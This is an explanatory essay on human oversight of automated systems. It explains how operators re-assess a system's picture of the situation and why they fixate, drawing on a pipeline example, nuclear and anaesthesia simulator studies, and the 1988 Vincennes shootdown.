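# Human oversight that re-assesses an automated system's picture of the situation, and when it fails

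## What does it mean to re-assess a system's picture of the situation?

Human oversight of an automated system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Much of this work consists of accepting or rejecting single recommendations or planned actions. But many automated systems also give their operators an account of what is going on, and their recommendations follow from that account. The *picture of the situation* is the working account that a system, a person or a team holds and acts on. *Re-assessment* means testing that picture against the evidence and revising it where it does not fit. The *re-assessor* is the person assigned to do this, whatever their job title. *Output approval* is the narrower job of accepting or rejecting one recommendation or action while taking the picture behind it as given.

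The problem is older than current AI. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, engineers, psychologists and regulators spent years studying how operators misread complex systems. Most of the evidence still comes from settings such as control rooms, operating theatres and air defence. The same problem now arises with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks and report what they did.

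### A pipeline at night

An invented case shows the difference between the two jobs. An operator is watching an oil pipeline from a control room when the pressure reading at one station falls sharply. The monitoring software compares the fall with past ones, labels it "transmitter fault" and excludes the reading from its calculations. Soon afterwards the pressure at the delivery end falls slightly, and the software recommends a higher pump speed to restore it. The operator checks that the pump has capacity and that the line will stay under its pressure limit, then approves. Twenty minutes later the software makes the same recommendation and she approves it again.

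The transmitter was working. The pipe has split, and each approval pushes more oil out through the crack.

Both approvals were right for a sound pipeline with one broken instrument, so a supervisor who checked each one against the operating manual would find nothing to correct. The harm came from that premise, which the person approving did not question either time. More careful approval of the same kind would not have helped her, because she was checking only the pump.

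Current frameworks for overseeing AI allow for re-assessing a system's picture of the situation, but they mostly describe approving its outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) models oversight as a loop in which people monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene, and its definition of oversight covers risks from a system's processes and its context of use. But the real-time oversight it describes consists of halting, changing or overriding single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch AI agents' errors.

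### From sensor to action

In the pipeline case, the wrong premise entered at the label. It could have entered at another step, because the system's picture of the situation goes through several steps before anyone acts on it.

| Step | In the pipeline case | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A transmitter measures pressure at one point | It drifts, freezes, or sits where it cannot register the event |
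| Data processing | Software filters the signal and assigns it to a section of pipe | Averaging hides a real drop, or the software assigns the reading to the wrong section |
| Label | Software matches the pattern to "transmitter fault" | The pattern fits a leak as well, and the software picks the commoner cause |
| Display | The screen shows the label and hides the reading | The operator cannot see the drop, or sees the command sent to a valve in place of its true position |
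| Human interpretation | The operator takes the line to be sound | She misses a cue, applies the wrong mental model, or puts the pieces together wrongly |
| Action | She raises the pump speed | She picks the wrong pump, or carries out perfectly an action that suits a different situation |

The last step also feeds back into the first. A faster pump restores some of the pressure at the delivery end, which makes it look as if the operator had understood the problem.

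*Cognitive Basis for Human Reliability Analysis* (2016), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a display failure at the Crystal River 3 nuclear plant. A spray valve on the pressurizer, the vessel that controls the pressure of the reactor's cooling water, stuck open while the control room showed it as closed. Pressure fell slowly, and the operators could not find the reason. Their procedures did not prompt them to verify that the spray valves were closed. They raised power to try to raise the pressure, and after the reactor shut down automatically, they bypassed some of its safety features for a time. Eventually a senior shift superintendent thought through what could cause such a loss of pressure, without assuming that the indicator was right. He closed a second valve on the same line, which stopped the loss, while the indicator still showed the spray valve as closed.

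Errors at several steps can also combine. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) describes a heart operation in which a controller gave the patient a drug that lowers blood pressure and monitored the flow by detecting drops. At first a closed valve in the tubing blocked the drug, and the controller sounded an alarm. A physician opened the valve. Because of how the staff had assembled the device, the drug then ran freely in a continuous stream. With no separate drops to detect, the controller repeated its alarm, with a message that appeared to mean that no drug was flowing. The patient's blood pressure was already falling, so the operator reasonably concluded that the patient no longer needed the drug and pressed "off", which cut the power to the controller but left the tube open.

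The patient's systolic pressure was above 160 torr when the infusion began, then fell below 60. The team looked for a cause and ruled out the controller because it was off. They later found that the drug bag was empty, though it had been full before the operation.

Pressing "off" was the right response to a drug that the patient did not need, so the incident has the same structure as the pipeline case. The patient suffered no lasting harm, though, because the team gave drugs that raised blood pressure regardless of why it had fallen. Woods and colleagues regard this ability to put diagnosis aside and stabilise the patient as crucial. A wrong picture does harm when the right action depends on the cause, but re-assessment can wait a few minutes when the same treatment works for every plausible cause.

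### Situation awareness

The pipeline operator lacked what researchers who study how people work with technical systems call *situation awareness*. This means perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean and projecting what will happen next. These are the three levels of a model that Mica Endsley published in 1995. The 2026 meta-review *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that reviews in many fields still treat the model as foundational.

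In the pipeline room, perception means noticing the falling reading and the drop at the delivery end. Comprehension means understanding that together they point to a leak. Projection means foreseeing that pumping faster will enlarge the spill. The operator could recite every item on her screen correctly and still lack comprehension and projection, because the screen's picture of the pipeline was wrong.

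NRC treats situation awareness as the momentary product of sensemaking, the deliberate effort to fit pieces of information into an account that explains them. Re-assessment is therefore a form of sensemaking, in which a person works on a picture of the situation and should gain better situation awareness as a result.

### In the loop and on the loop

Discussions of oversight usually describe a human as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but writers use the terms loosely. Mitchell and colleagues use "in the loop" for any arrangement in which people take an active part in a system's operation, for instance by validating output or labelling data. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a sharper distinction based on what the person's contribution causes.

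By their definition, a *human in the loop* is part of the decision, like a gate, and the process cannot produce an effective decision without her contribution. They compare a *human on the loop* to a switch, because she stands outside a process that produces decisions by default and can prevent, change or override them. If the person does nothing, a system that needs her approval waits, while one that gives her a limited time to veto goes ahead. Her role differs in kind between these two arrangements, although a widely used scale of automation puts them on neighbouring rungs, as if the second only gave the machine a little more authority. A person whose signature is compulsory is in the loop, even if signing has become routine.

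Output approval can take either form, but re-assessment is corrective. The software labels the pressure drop and the operator acts on the label whether or not anyone questions it, so the re-assessor intervenes from outside that process. Baum and Laux list several things a corrector can act on: the AI system, the people working with it, their tools, the organisation around them and the resulting decision. A re-assessor might clear the fault label in the software, or leave the software alone and persuade the operator that the transmitter works.

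The classification depends on the process. Suppose the pipeline company requires the re-assessor's consent before anyone restarts a pump after an alarm. She is then in the loop for the restart but still a corrector for the picture. One person may also hold both roles throughout, as the operator would if the company expected her to run the line and doubt the software at the same time. Baum and Laux see a tension there, because running a process makes a person familiar with it but may reduce the critical distance that oversight needs. They suggest adding an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or designing the system to display disagreements with outside benchmarks.

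### Independent evidence and automation bias

Critical distance is little help to a re-assessor who can see only the system's own output. *Independent evidence* is evidence whose errors do not share a cause with the errors of the system being checked. A second screen that plots the same pressure transmitter adds nothing if the transmitter has drifted. Flow meters at the two ends of the pipe, with their own wiring, can also fail, but not for the same reason. In the operating theatre, the independent evidence was the level in the drug bag, which was falling regardless of what the controller counted. But an aluminium shield hid the level, and the controller's sensor blocked the view of the chamber where the fluid ran. The team turned their attention to the bags only when they went to hang another one.

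A checker can also lose independence by adopting the system's way of assessing the situation. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, comes to assess danger to patients the way its predictive model does. She can override an alert and still be reasoning with the system's categories. Their test is whether she could, in principle, have formed the same judgement by other means. Mitchell and colleagues set a similar condition for overseeing AI agents: a human in the loop is worth having only if she "can independently see into the loop".

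The demand matters because of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The pipeline operator shows one of its two forms when she acts on a false label. She would show the other if she overlooked a leak because no leak alarm had sounded.

### The re-assessment cycle

A re-assessor therefore needs a method that examines more than the label. The data/frame theory of the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues describes how people make sense of confusing situations, and NRC adopts it as part of its account of operators' thinking. A frame is a structure, such as a story, a map or a diagnosis, that explains the data a person has and guides the search for more. When something surprises people, they may question the frame, preserve it by explaining the surprise away, compare it with other frames, or replace it. Klein's group observed these activities in no fixed order,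 but someone assigned to re-assess needs one. A workable order is as follows.

1. State the current picture as a claim that could be false: "The line is sound and one transmitter has failed."
2. List what the claim predicts. If only the transmitter has failed, the pressure at neighbouring stations should hold steady, and as much oil should leave the pipe as enters it.
3. Look for what does not fit. The pressure at the delivery end sagged, and a broken instrument upstream cannot lower the pressure of the oil.
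4. Form at least one rival account that covers the misfit. A leak would do it, and so would a valve that has partly closed.
5. Seek evidence on which the accounts disagree, from a source independent of the one in doubt.
6. Revise the picture or confirm it.
7. Tell the people who are acting on it, and say what has changed.

Considering alternative explanations helps a person work out which data to look for. NRC describes experts who set up a "logical competitor set" of one or two serious alternatives to the current explanation, to find out which data would distinguish between the explanations. Experts can sometimes weigh up to three alternatives at once. Without an alternative in mind, a person tends to collect readings that fit the current picture but would also fit several others.

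A short calculation shows why the re-assessor looks for disagreement in step 5. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine in ten pressure drops of this shape come from bad transmitters and one in ten from a leak. The software's label was then a sensible first guess, and the odds of a leak are 1 to 9. Suppose also that the flow meters at the two ends disagree in 80 percent of leaks and in 5 percent of transmitter faults. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of those two figures, which is 16. If the re-assessor finds that the meters disagree, the odds of a leak become 16 to 9, a probability of 64 percent. The second plot of the same transmitter shows the same drop whichever account is true, so its ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however many screens repeat it.

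The cycle can properly end by confirming the existing picture. Woods and colleagues point out that false alarms can be frequent in many systems, and that good diagnosis sometimes means discounting data that do not fit. Someone who revises at every signal never builds a coherent picture. The opposite failure is *fixation*, which means not revising an assessment despite available evidence that should have prompted revision. Because evidence in these settings arrives piecemeal while the situation changes, each assessment is provisional, and the re-assessor returns to the first step when new data come in.

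### What the task presupposes

The re-assessment cycle requires data, time and knowledge. The re-assessor needs the readings behind the system's label and at least one independent source. Gaube and colleagues add that relevant cues must arrive in time and in a form people can notice, and that overseers can miss cues scattered across several displays. She also needs enough time to complete the steps before the action becomes irreversible. Finally, she must know the plant or the airspace and how the automated system fails, because otherwise she can't derive predictions from a picture or think of an alternative to it.

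She also needs authority over the system's picture of the situation. According to Gaube and colleagues, the capacity to intervene includes permission, skill and willingness to act, and some intervention must be feasible in the circumstances. The pipeline operator could refuse a higher pump speed, but to re-assess she would also have needed the authority to reject the fault label, call for the meter readings and have the line treated as leaking while someone went to look.

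## Why do people keep a first picture when the evidence turns against it?

The pipeline operator never saw the flow readings that counted against the fault label. If she had seen them and kept treating the transmitter as broken, that would have been fixation. Woods and colleagues set two conditions for fixation. First, the same assessment, or the behaviour that follows from it, must persist over time, so one misread gauge does not count. Second, the person must have had opportunities to revise, meaning cues she had or could have had that could have started a revision if she had noticed them and read them properly. An operator who has never learned what a flow imbalance means has a gap in her knowledge, not a fixation.

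Fixation usually begins with a sensible judgement. According to Woods and colleagues, people's first assessment tends to fit the partial information they have early on, but it becomes a problem when they don't revise it as the incident develops. They cite the crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as teams that seem to have made this mistake.

### Three patterns of fixation

In 1990 Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three patterns of behaviour in fixated people, and each could occur in the pipeline control room.

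- **"Everything but that."** People consider many explanations but never the correct one. The operator suspects the transmitter, then the software, then a pump, and tries a remedy for each without once thinking of a leak. From outside, her behaviour looks incoherent.
- **"This and nothing else."** People stick to one explanation or strategy and repeat it. The operator has a technician reset the transmitter, sees no improvement, and has him reset it again. People in this state often notice that nothing is working, and carry on.
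- **"Everything is O.K."** People do not react to the change at all. The operator sees that the flow meters disagree and decides that they must be due for calibration.

Some writers define fixation more narrowly. *No simple fix for fixation errors*, a paper on anaesthesia, defines it as concentrating on one aspect of a case at the expense of more relevant ones. That fits "this and nothing else" but leaves out an operator who has several ideas, all wrong. The wider definition is more useful to a re-assessor because a team that is calm, or busy and full of ideas, can be stuck without looking it.

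### Garden-path problems

People tend to fixate on their first answer in a *garden-path problem*, where strong early cues suggest a wrong answer and weaker later cues suggest the right one. Johnson and Thompson (1981), in *Strolling Down the Garden Path*, wrote about tasks of this kind on which experts are prone to err. Johnson, Moen and Thompson (1988), in *Garden Path Errors in Diagnostic Reasoning*, traced the errors to people applying "a problem-solving process that works most of the time" to a class of problems that it does not suit.

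Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues, in *LCS*, picked cases like this from hospital records of congenital heart disease. In one, the heart sounds are typical of an atrial septal defect, a common condition in which there is a hole between the heart's upper chambers. The patient actually has a rarer fault, in which the veins from the lungs drain into the wrong side of the heart. The sounds fit both conditions because both overload the right side of the heart, but other findings in the file conflict with the more common diagnosis.

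Feltovich and colleagues asked four medical students, four trainees and four experts to diagnose four cases each while thinking aloud. Two of the experts estimated that they had looked after between 5,000 and 10,000 such patients. The researchers found consistent differences between the levels of experience, and errors that recurred among the less experienced.

This complicates the claim by Woods and colleagues that garden-path errors do not come from gaps in knowledge. A diagnostician can reject the more common disease only if she knows fairly precisely which findings it excludes. If her idea of the disease is vaguer, the contrary finding looks like normal variation and nothing prompts her to think again. So the same finding may give one doctor, but not another, an opportunity to revise the diagnosis.

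### How a picture survives contrary evidence

Woods and colleagues list several mental processes that can produce fixation. In one, the operator's attention does not shift when it should. She may be busy with a pump when the flow meters start to give conflicting readings, or have heard so many nuisance alarms that she no longer reacts to them.

People can also fail to think of relevant things they know. Woods and Cook, in *Perspectives on Human Error*, call knowledge *inert* when a person can use it only in certain contexts. The operator might explain correctly in a classroom how a split pipe shows up on the meters, then not think of it during a night shift, especially if she has never had to put those facts together. Accident investigators often find that the people involved knew the crucial fact but saw its significance only afterwards.

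Or she may notice the odd reading but have no alternative explanation that accounts for it. A strong preference for single-cause explanations can also mislead people. Patterson, Roth and Woods (2001), in *Predicting Vulnerabilities in Computer-Supported Inferential Analysis under Data Overload*, describe an example from the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. A software failure was the most plausible explanation, but it did not account for an unexpected rolling force during the ascent. Explaining all the observations also required an unrelated mechanical fault.

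According to Klein's data/frame theory, contrary evidence can have so little effect because a person's frame determines what she treats as data. Once the operator accepts "transmitter fault" as the explanation, she treats the low pressure reading as information about the instrument rather than the oil.

She can then *elaborate* the frame. She looks up the maintenance log and finds that the transmitter is eleven years old, which adds detail to her explanation but doesn't test it. When the pressure at the delivery end falls, she can *preserve* the frame by supposing that the customer has started to draw more oil. Or she can *reframe* by taking the low reading as real. She would then see the two nuisances at different stations as signs of one leak, and her best evidence would be a number that the software had discarded.

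Preserving a frame is not a mistake in itself. She may be right that the customer opened a valve, but she needs to ring the customer to find out.

### Anchoring, confirmation bias and fixation

Two terms from the psychology of judgement overlap with fixation. *Anchoring* is the tendency for a starting value to influence later estimates. Two people who see the same evidence may reach different estimates because one began at 90 percent and the other at 50. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to look for information that supports an existing view and to give it more weight. *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) divides confirmation bias into persistence in early beliefs and a one-sided search for evidence.

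"Fixation" describes keeping a first picture despite contrary evidence, but doesn't explain why a person kept it. The reason may be anchoring or confirmation bias, but the person may instead have missed a reading or failed to apply something they knew (inert knowledge). An anchored person may still revise in the right direction, though not far enough, and eventually reach the right conclusion.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the effects of such errors can differ. An air-defence crew, like that of the US cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down an airliner in 1988, has to decide whether an approaching aircraft is hostile or civilian. At first the two are equally likely, so the odds that it is hostile are 1 to 1. The first cue is four times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a civilian one, so its likelihood ratio is 4 and the odds become 4 to 1. Three contrary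 cues follow, each a third as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a civilian one. The correct final odds are 4 × ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓, or 4 to 27, so the probability that the aircraft is hostile is about 13 percent.

Now suppose the crew discounts the contrary cues, treating each as if its likelihood ratio were 0.9. The odds are then 4 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 2.9 to 1, so the crew still thinks the aircraft is probably hostile. The crew could also make a different mistake and count the first cue twice, perhaps because one officer repeats another's report and the crew takes it for a second observation. The odds then start at 16 to 1, but the crew still gives the contrary cues their full weight.

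| Evidence so far | Correct probability of hostile | Contrary cues discounted to 0.9 | First cue counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| First cue | 80% | 80% | 94% |
| One contrary cue | 57% | 78% | 84% |
| Two contrary cues | 31% | 76% | 64% |
| Three contrary cues | 13% | 74% | 37% |

Double counting makes the crew far too confident at first, but the third contrary cue brings them below even odds. The error from discounting lasts longer. If each contrary cue multiplies the odds by only 0.9, it would take fourteen of them to make "hostile" the less likely answer, compared with two at full weight.

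The correct column assumes that the three contrary cues are independent. If all three reports trace back to one radar return, the crew should count them once and stop at 57 percent. The discount may also be justified. If faulty readings on a ship are so common that hostile aircraft produce the contrary cue almost as often as civilian ones do, the cue's true likelihood ratio could be 0.9, and 74 percent would be the right answer. An observer would need to know how good the cues are to tell whether a stubborn crew is biased.

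### What people did in simulators

A study of anaesthetists suggests that thinking of more explanations is not enough to overcome fixation. Jenny Rudolph put 39 advanced trainees in a simulated operating theatre, where each took over the care of a woman who urgently needed her appendix out. Her blood oxygen began to fall. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little paralysing drug could each have explained it, but the trainee had evidence against all of them. The actual cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube, which let through too little air to keep her alive.

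Nine of the 39 made the correct diagnosis. Rudolph followed what the trainees said as they worked, went through the video with them afterwards, and sorted them into four modes. Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll (2008), in *The Dynamics of Diagnosing*, give the results, with averages for each mode:

| Mode | Trainees | Diagnoses considered | Times they considered their favourite | Treatment steps per diagnosis | Solved the problem |
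|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Fixated | 11 | 3.8 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Vagabond | 17 | 6.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 3.6 | 7 |

The fixated trainees settled early on a plausible diagnosis, kept returning to it and repeated the same treatment step. But the largest group, the "vagabonds", considered more diagnoses than the successful trainees. They jumped from one to the next without doing enough of the standard steps to rule any of them out. Rudolph sorted people by how they worked, so the differences in steps and diagnoses partly result from the sorting. Still, all seven who restored the patient's breathing came from the group that followed its ideas through.

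Morrison and colleagues built a mathematical model of how the modes arise. Each treatment step produces new cues, which the doctor uses to update how plausible the leading diagnosis seems. The more plausible it seems, the less weight new cues get, so a diagnosis that gains a little support early becomes harder to dislodge. They call this the "self-fulfilling interpretation loop". In the aircraft example, this would mean that the discount grows as the crew becomes more certain, instead of staying fixed at 0.9. Some people lose their openness quickly after a small gain in plausibility, while others stay open for longer. Morrison and colleagues found little in earlier research about the exact shape of the relationship between plausibility and openness, so that part of the model is an assumption.

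People can change their minds repeatedly and still keep the part of the picture that is wrong, as nuclear operators did in a simulator study. In 2014 five licensed crews handled two simulated emergencies at Halden in Norway, and Andersen and colleagues later re-analysed the recordings. In one scenario an explosion shook a plant with three steam generators. A small leak opened in generator 2 twelve minutes after the start, and a tube in generator 3 ruptured at twenty minutes. The rupture grew until the fortieth minute and masked the smaller leak. The crews needed to isolate both generators to keep radioactive material out of the atmosphere.

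For eight minutes, only one generator was leaking. Some crews at first attributed the readings from generator 3 to "shine", radiation that reaches a detector from a larger leak nearby. When generator 3 got worse, they attributed generator 2's readings to shine instead. In terms of Klein's theory, they preserved the frame of a single leak and changed only which generator they thought was leaking.

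Only one of the five crews found both leaks through its own search. Its members were talking about a "ruptured steam generator or generators" when other crews already spoke of one. Two crews sent a field operator to take samples and never followed up. In another crew, two members repeatedly suggested testing generator 2, but the supervisor believed otherwise and the crew dropped the idea. The fifth crew found the second leak when the field operator, played by the experimenters, called to report radiation in both generators. This fits a finding from earlier nuclear research that breaking a fixation usually takes someone with a fresh viewpoint.

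That crew had the highest average score for the scenario, 4.7 out of 5, against 2.7 to 3.8 for the others. In the second scenario it again searched actively for alternatives but scored only 2.5, because it handled one leak and the cooling of the plant poorly.

Andersen and colleagues read the results as evidence of confirmation bias, but they describe their analysis as exploratory, and it covered only five crews. A competing explanation is that the crews may have been doing what they were rewarded for in training. The emergency procedures covered how to treat symptoms and never required operators to find the cause. All the crews made some effort to get samples early on, and all but one gave up after they entered those procedures.

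People can also keep a first picture because they stop looking too soon. Patterson and colleagues asked ten professional intelligence analysts to prepare a short briefing from about 2,000 documents on the Ariane loss, in a session of three to four hours. They analysed the work of eight, all of whom narrowed a keyword search, opened 4 to 29 documents and relied heavily on one to four of them.

Four of these analysts built their briefings on documents the researchers had rated the best in the collection. They worked for 78 minutes on average, opened 22 documents and made no inaccurate statements. The other four worked for 32 minutes, opened 7 documents and made six inaccurate statements between them. The two groups were about equally experienced. Patterson and colleagues think persistence is the best explanation. But the study didn't assign analysts to work for different lengths of time, and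 with only eight people, some other difference could be responsible.

One analyst in the faster group read two reports that disagreed about why the rocket had swivelled and gave no sign of noticing. Asked about the decision to stop, the analyst said, "It doesn't look like anybody will have any different opinions." The analyst also reported that the scientific programme whose satellites were on board was finished, which a report from the day after the accident had predicted. Within seven months the plan was to rebuild all four satellites, but the analyst had not opened any document that said so.

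This could count as fixation if having the later reports in the database gave the analyst an "opportunity to revise". The analyst could have found them there, but nothing on the screen showed that the story had changed. Patterson and colleagues set out to study data overload, not fixation.

### Bias, or a sound strategy in the wrong place?

Researchers disagree about how to describe this tendency. Andersen and colleagues call it bias, a systematic lean in people's judgement that better procedures or training might correct. Woods and Cook prefer the term *local rationality*, meaning that people use what they know to pursue their goals, given what they can see and have time to consider. Nobody can gather all the evidence or consider every hypothesis during an emergency, so practitioners rely on shortcuts that usually work. Errors happen when they use a shortcut on a problem it does not suit,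 as in a garden-path case.

Woods and Cook cite some evidence for the shortcuts from experiments by John Payne and his colleagues, in which simplified methods of choosing led to more correct choices under time pressure than fuller methods did. Woods and colleagues add that many findings on bias come from college students doing artificial tasks, and they question how much those findings explain about a disaster that the researchers have not examined in detail.

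The best argument for this side comes from the vagabonds in the operating theatre. A doctor has to believe in a diagnosis long enough to carry out the steps that would test it. In *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, a 2009 paper on the same 39 trainees, Rudolph's group concluded that confirmation bias, usually considered dysfunctional, can be helpful.

But the problem cannot be the whole explanation. The trainees had similar training and faced the same patient, and nine of them reached the right diagnosis. One nuclear crew kept two possibilities open when four did not. Local rationality is also hard to refute, because almost any action looks reasonable once an investigator has worked out what the person knew, noticed and wanted. The idea is useful for finding out why someone went wrong, but much less useful for predicting who will.

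Settling the dispute depends partly on knowing how often the same habits give the right answer in ordinary incidents, which these simulations could not show. The researchers gave people only difficult problems, so they saw the errors that persistence causes but not how often it helps. Someone who sticks to her first diagnosis and is right in 98 cases out of 100 has a good strategy, even if she does badly in a simulator that presents only the other two.

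The answer affects what an organisation should do. If fixation is mostly bias, it makes sense to train people to look for evidence against their own views. If it is mostly a good strategy used in the wrong situation, general warnings to keep an open mind could make ordinary performance worse, and it would be better to help people recognise the unusual case. Marvin Cohen's chapter in *Decision Making in Action* (Klein, 1993) takes a middle course, arguing that decision aids should support better versions of the strategies people already prefer. That seems right for the anaesthetists, who needed to test their favourite diagnosis properly and move on if it failed.

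Revising too readily is the opposite of fixation. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner called it "thematic vagabonding", and Rudolph took her label from him. If nineteen out of twenty contrary signals on a shift are false, an operator who starts over at each one will abandon a correct picture nineteen times to catch one error. She will also be busy rebuilding it when the real signal comes. Woods and colleagues wrote in 1994 that there was little research on how practitioners balance revising a picture against keeping it coherent.

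### Judging fixation in hindsight

A serious weakness in the concept of fixation is that anyone who calls a past decision fixated has to say which cue should have changed the person's mind, usually when the outcome is already known. Woods and colleagues themselves warn that there is no simple standard for when a cue should have been enough, and that it is easy to pick one out after the event. Once somebody points out the right diagnosis, it seems obvious even to the people who missed it.

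Woods and Cook review experiments on two related effects. One is *outcome bias*, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. In a 1991 study, Robert Caplan and his colleagues asked anaesthetists to assess cases with identical care but different outcomes. The anaesthetists consistently rated the care as substandard when the patient was harmed and as up to standard when the outcome was neutral.

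*Hindsight bias* is the tendency of people who know an outcome to overestimate how well they could have foreseen it. In experiments that began in 1975, Baruch Fischhoff told some participants how a historical episode had ended and asked them to estimate the chances of each possible ending as if they did not know. They still rated the ending they had been told as more likely than other participants did, even after a warning about the effect. People also misremember what they had expected.

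An accident report that lists the cues a crew "ignored" may therefore overstate how clear those cues were. In the steam generator case, the radiation readings from generator 2 look like plain evidence of the second leak to a reader who knows about it, but the crews saw readings that shine could also have produced, from a generator whose pressure stayed stable for long periods.

Simulators help with part of this, because the researchers decide in advance what is wrong and which cues will appear, and so do not have to pick out the important cues afterwards. But the people who score the recordings still know the answer. A fairer test would stop the recording at several points and ask other qualified operators, who do not know how it ends, what they think is happening. If most of them would have looked for a second leak by minute thirty, the crew that did not look missed a real opportunity. If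 they too would have blamed shine, the cue was weaker than it seems in hindsight.

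## How did air-defence crews come to fire on civilian and friendly aircraft?

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, connects a radar to computers, displays and missile launchers. Aegis stores its data on tape, so investigators had an unusually good record of what the consoles had shown and could compare it with what the crew reported.

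The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) consists mainly of the report by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry. It also includes comments by two of his superiors, General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. All three accepted the tapes, but they disagreed about how much the crew's errors had mattered.

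### Seven minutes on the *Vincennes*

Iranian gunboats had fired on a helicopter from the *Vincennes* that morning, and at 06:43 Greenwich time the ship began shelling two groups of them. Four minutes later Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners shared with the Iranian air force. The flight was 27 minutes late, and its route led almost directly over the ship.

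Aircraft carry transponders that answer coded radio queries as part of a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). Civil and military aircraft both use its Mode III, while only military aircraft use Mode II. The tapes show that Flight 655 answered in Mode III, with the code 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit.

| Time | Distance in nautical miles | Altitude on the tapes | What the crew did or reported |
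|---|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 | 900 ft | An operator labels the track "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders require for every track from Iran |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 ft | The identification supervisor reports a Mode II signal and a "possible F-14" |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 ft | The captain's air-warfare adviser reports an Iranian F-14 to the regional commander |
| 06:52 | 20 | About 10,000 ft | The captain holds fire at the distance where he had planned to shoot |
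| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 ft | Altitude reports are still correct, but within the minute they change to "descending" |
| 06:54 | 12 | 12,370 ft | Five seconds into the minute, the captain turns the firing key |
| 06:54:43 | 8 | 13,500 ft | The first missile hits |

The Mode II report was false. The supervisor had seen a reply with the code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. But his equipment queried whatever lay inside a "range gate", a band of distance that the operator set by hand. He selected the airliner as it left the runway and did not move the gate for almost 90 seconds, so his queries still went to Bandar Abbas while his screen showed the airliner flying towards the ship. Fogarty thought a military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the reply, because the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far. The main Aegis computers, which match each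 reply to a track, never registered Mode II for Flight 655.

The reports of a descent were also false. They came mainly from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed air data to the command team. He reported that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed as it approached the ship, but it climbed the whole way.

Captain Will Rogers first heard of a possible air threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. Reports that the aircraft was descending reached him only in the last 20 to 30 seconds.

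The data in Aegis were largely right, and the crew introduced the error. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the system was at fault. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. However, accurate data did not necessarily give Aegis the right picture of the situation. It measured where the aircraft was and how it moved, but as Crowe pointed out, it was not built to recognise types of aircraft. The first hostile label came from a rule about where tracks began, and a crew member entered "F-14" by hand.

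### Who could have corrected the picture?

Several people had evidence against identifying the aircraft as a fighter. The information coordinator queried the aircraft again after the Mode II report and got only Mode III. Fighters also use Mode III, so this did not rule one out, but it meant the identification depended on a Mode II signal that nobody could reproduce.

The captain's air-warfare adviser, who sat next to him, had a readout of the aircraft's altitude but did not look at it when he passed on reports that the aircraft was descending. "Data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people," he told the inquiry, meaning colleagues he knew to be reliable. Crist wrote that a quick glance would have shown the altitude increasing. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the Pentagon faulted the adviser for not adequately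 verifying what he told the captain.

One officer watched the track climb past 8,000 feet, jumped up and called "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, to Rogers and the adviser. Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. More than two minutes remained, but the inquiry's timeline does not show anyone testing the suggestion. The crew had a reading that would have supported it, but nobody was responsible for checking the suggestion against that reading.

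Rogers could have checked for himself, but he was directing the gun battle, and the large screens in front of him could not show altitude. One of the ship's two guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other, which sent books and loose equipment flying. The regional commander approved the engagement on condition that the ship warned the aircraft first, but had no working data link and could not verify anything in the time available.

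The ship's anti-air warfare coordinator should have been another check. But Rogers had reorganised the team for the Gulf, moving most of that job to the adviser and leaving a less experienced officer as coordinator. In the last two minutes, this officer struggled with the firing sequence. He pressed "engage" several times when the next step was to select a weapon, while another operator repeatedly pressed, more than 20 times in all, a button that needed the coordinator's authorisation. Crist concluded that the reorganisation had in effect removed a double check on the air reports.

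### What "scenario fulfilment" meant

Fogarty couldn't explain why the coordinator had reported the aircraft descending when his console showed it climbing, so he asked the Navy for a psychiatrist and a physiologist. Drawing on their analysis, he suggested that once the coordinator believed the aircraft was an F-14, he "distorted data flow in an unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit" the scenario he already expected. The report calls this *scenario fulfilment*.

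Crist reasoned that the coordinator had no doubt that an Iranian F-14 was heading for the ship and ignoring warnings, and that someone so certain may reject conflicting data and misperceive things in ways that fit the belief. An attacking fighter might well descend towards its target, so a descent would have fitted what the coordinator already believed.

The captain was told something different from what the console showed, so fixation alone does not explain what happened. Even a captain willing to revise his view would have heard nothing to make him do so.

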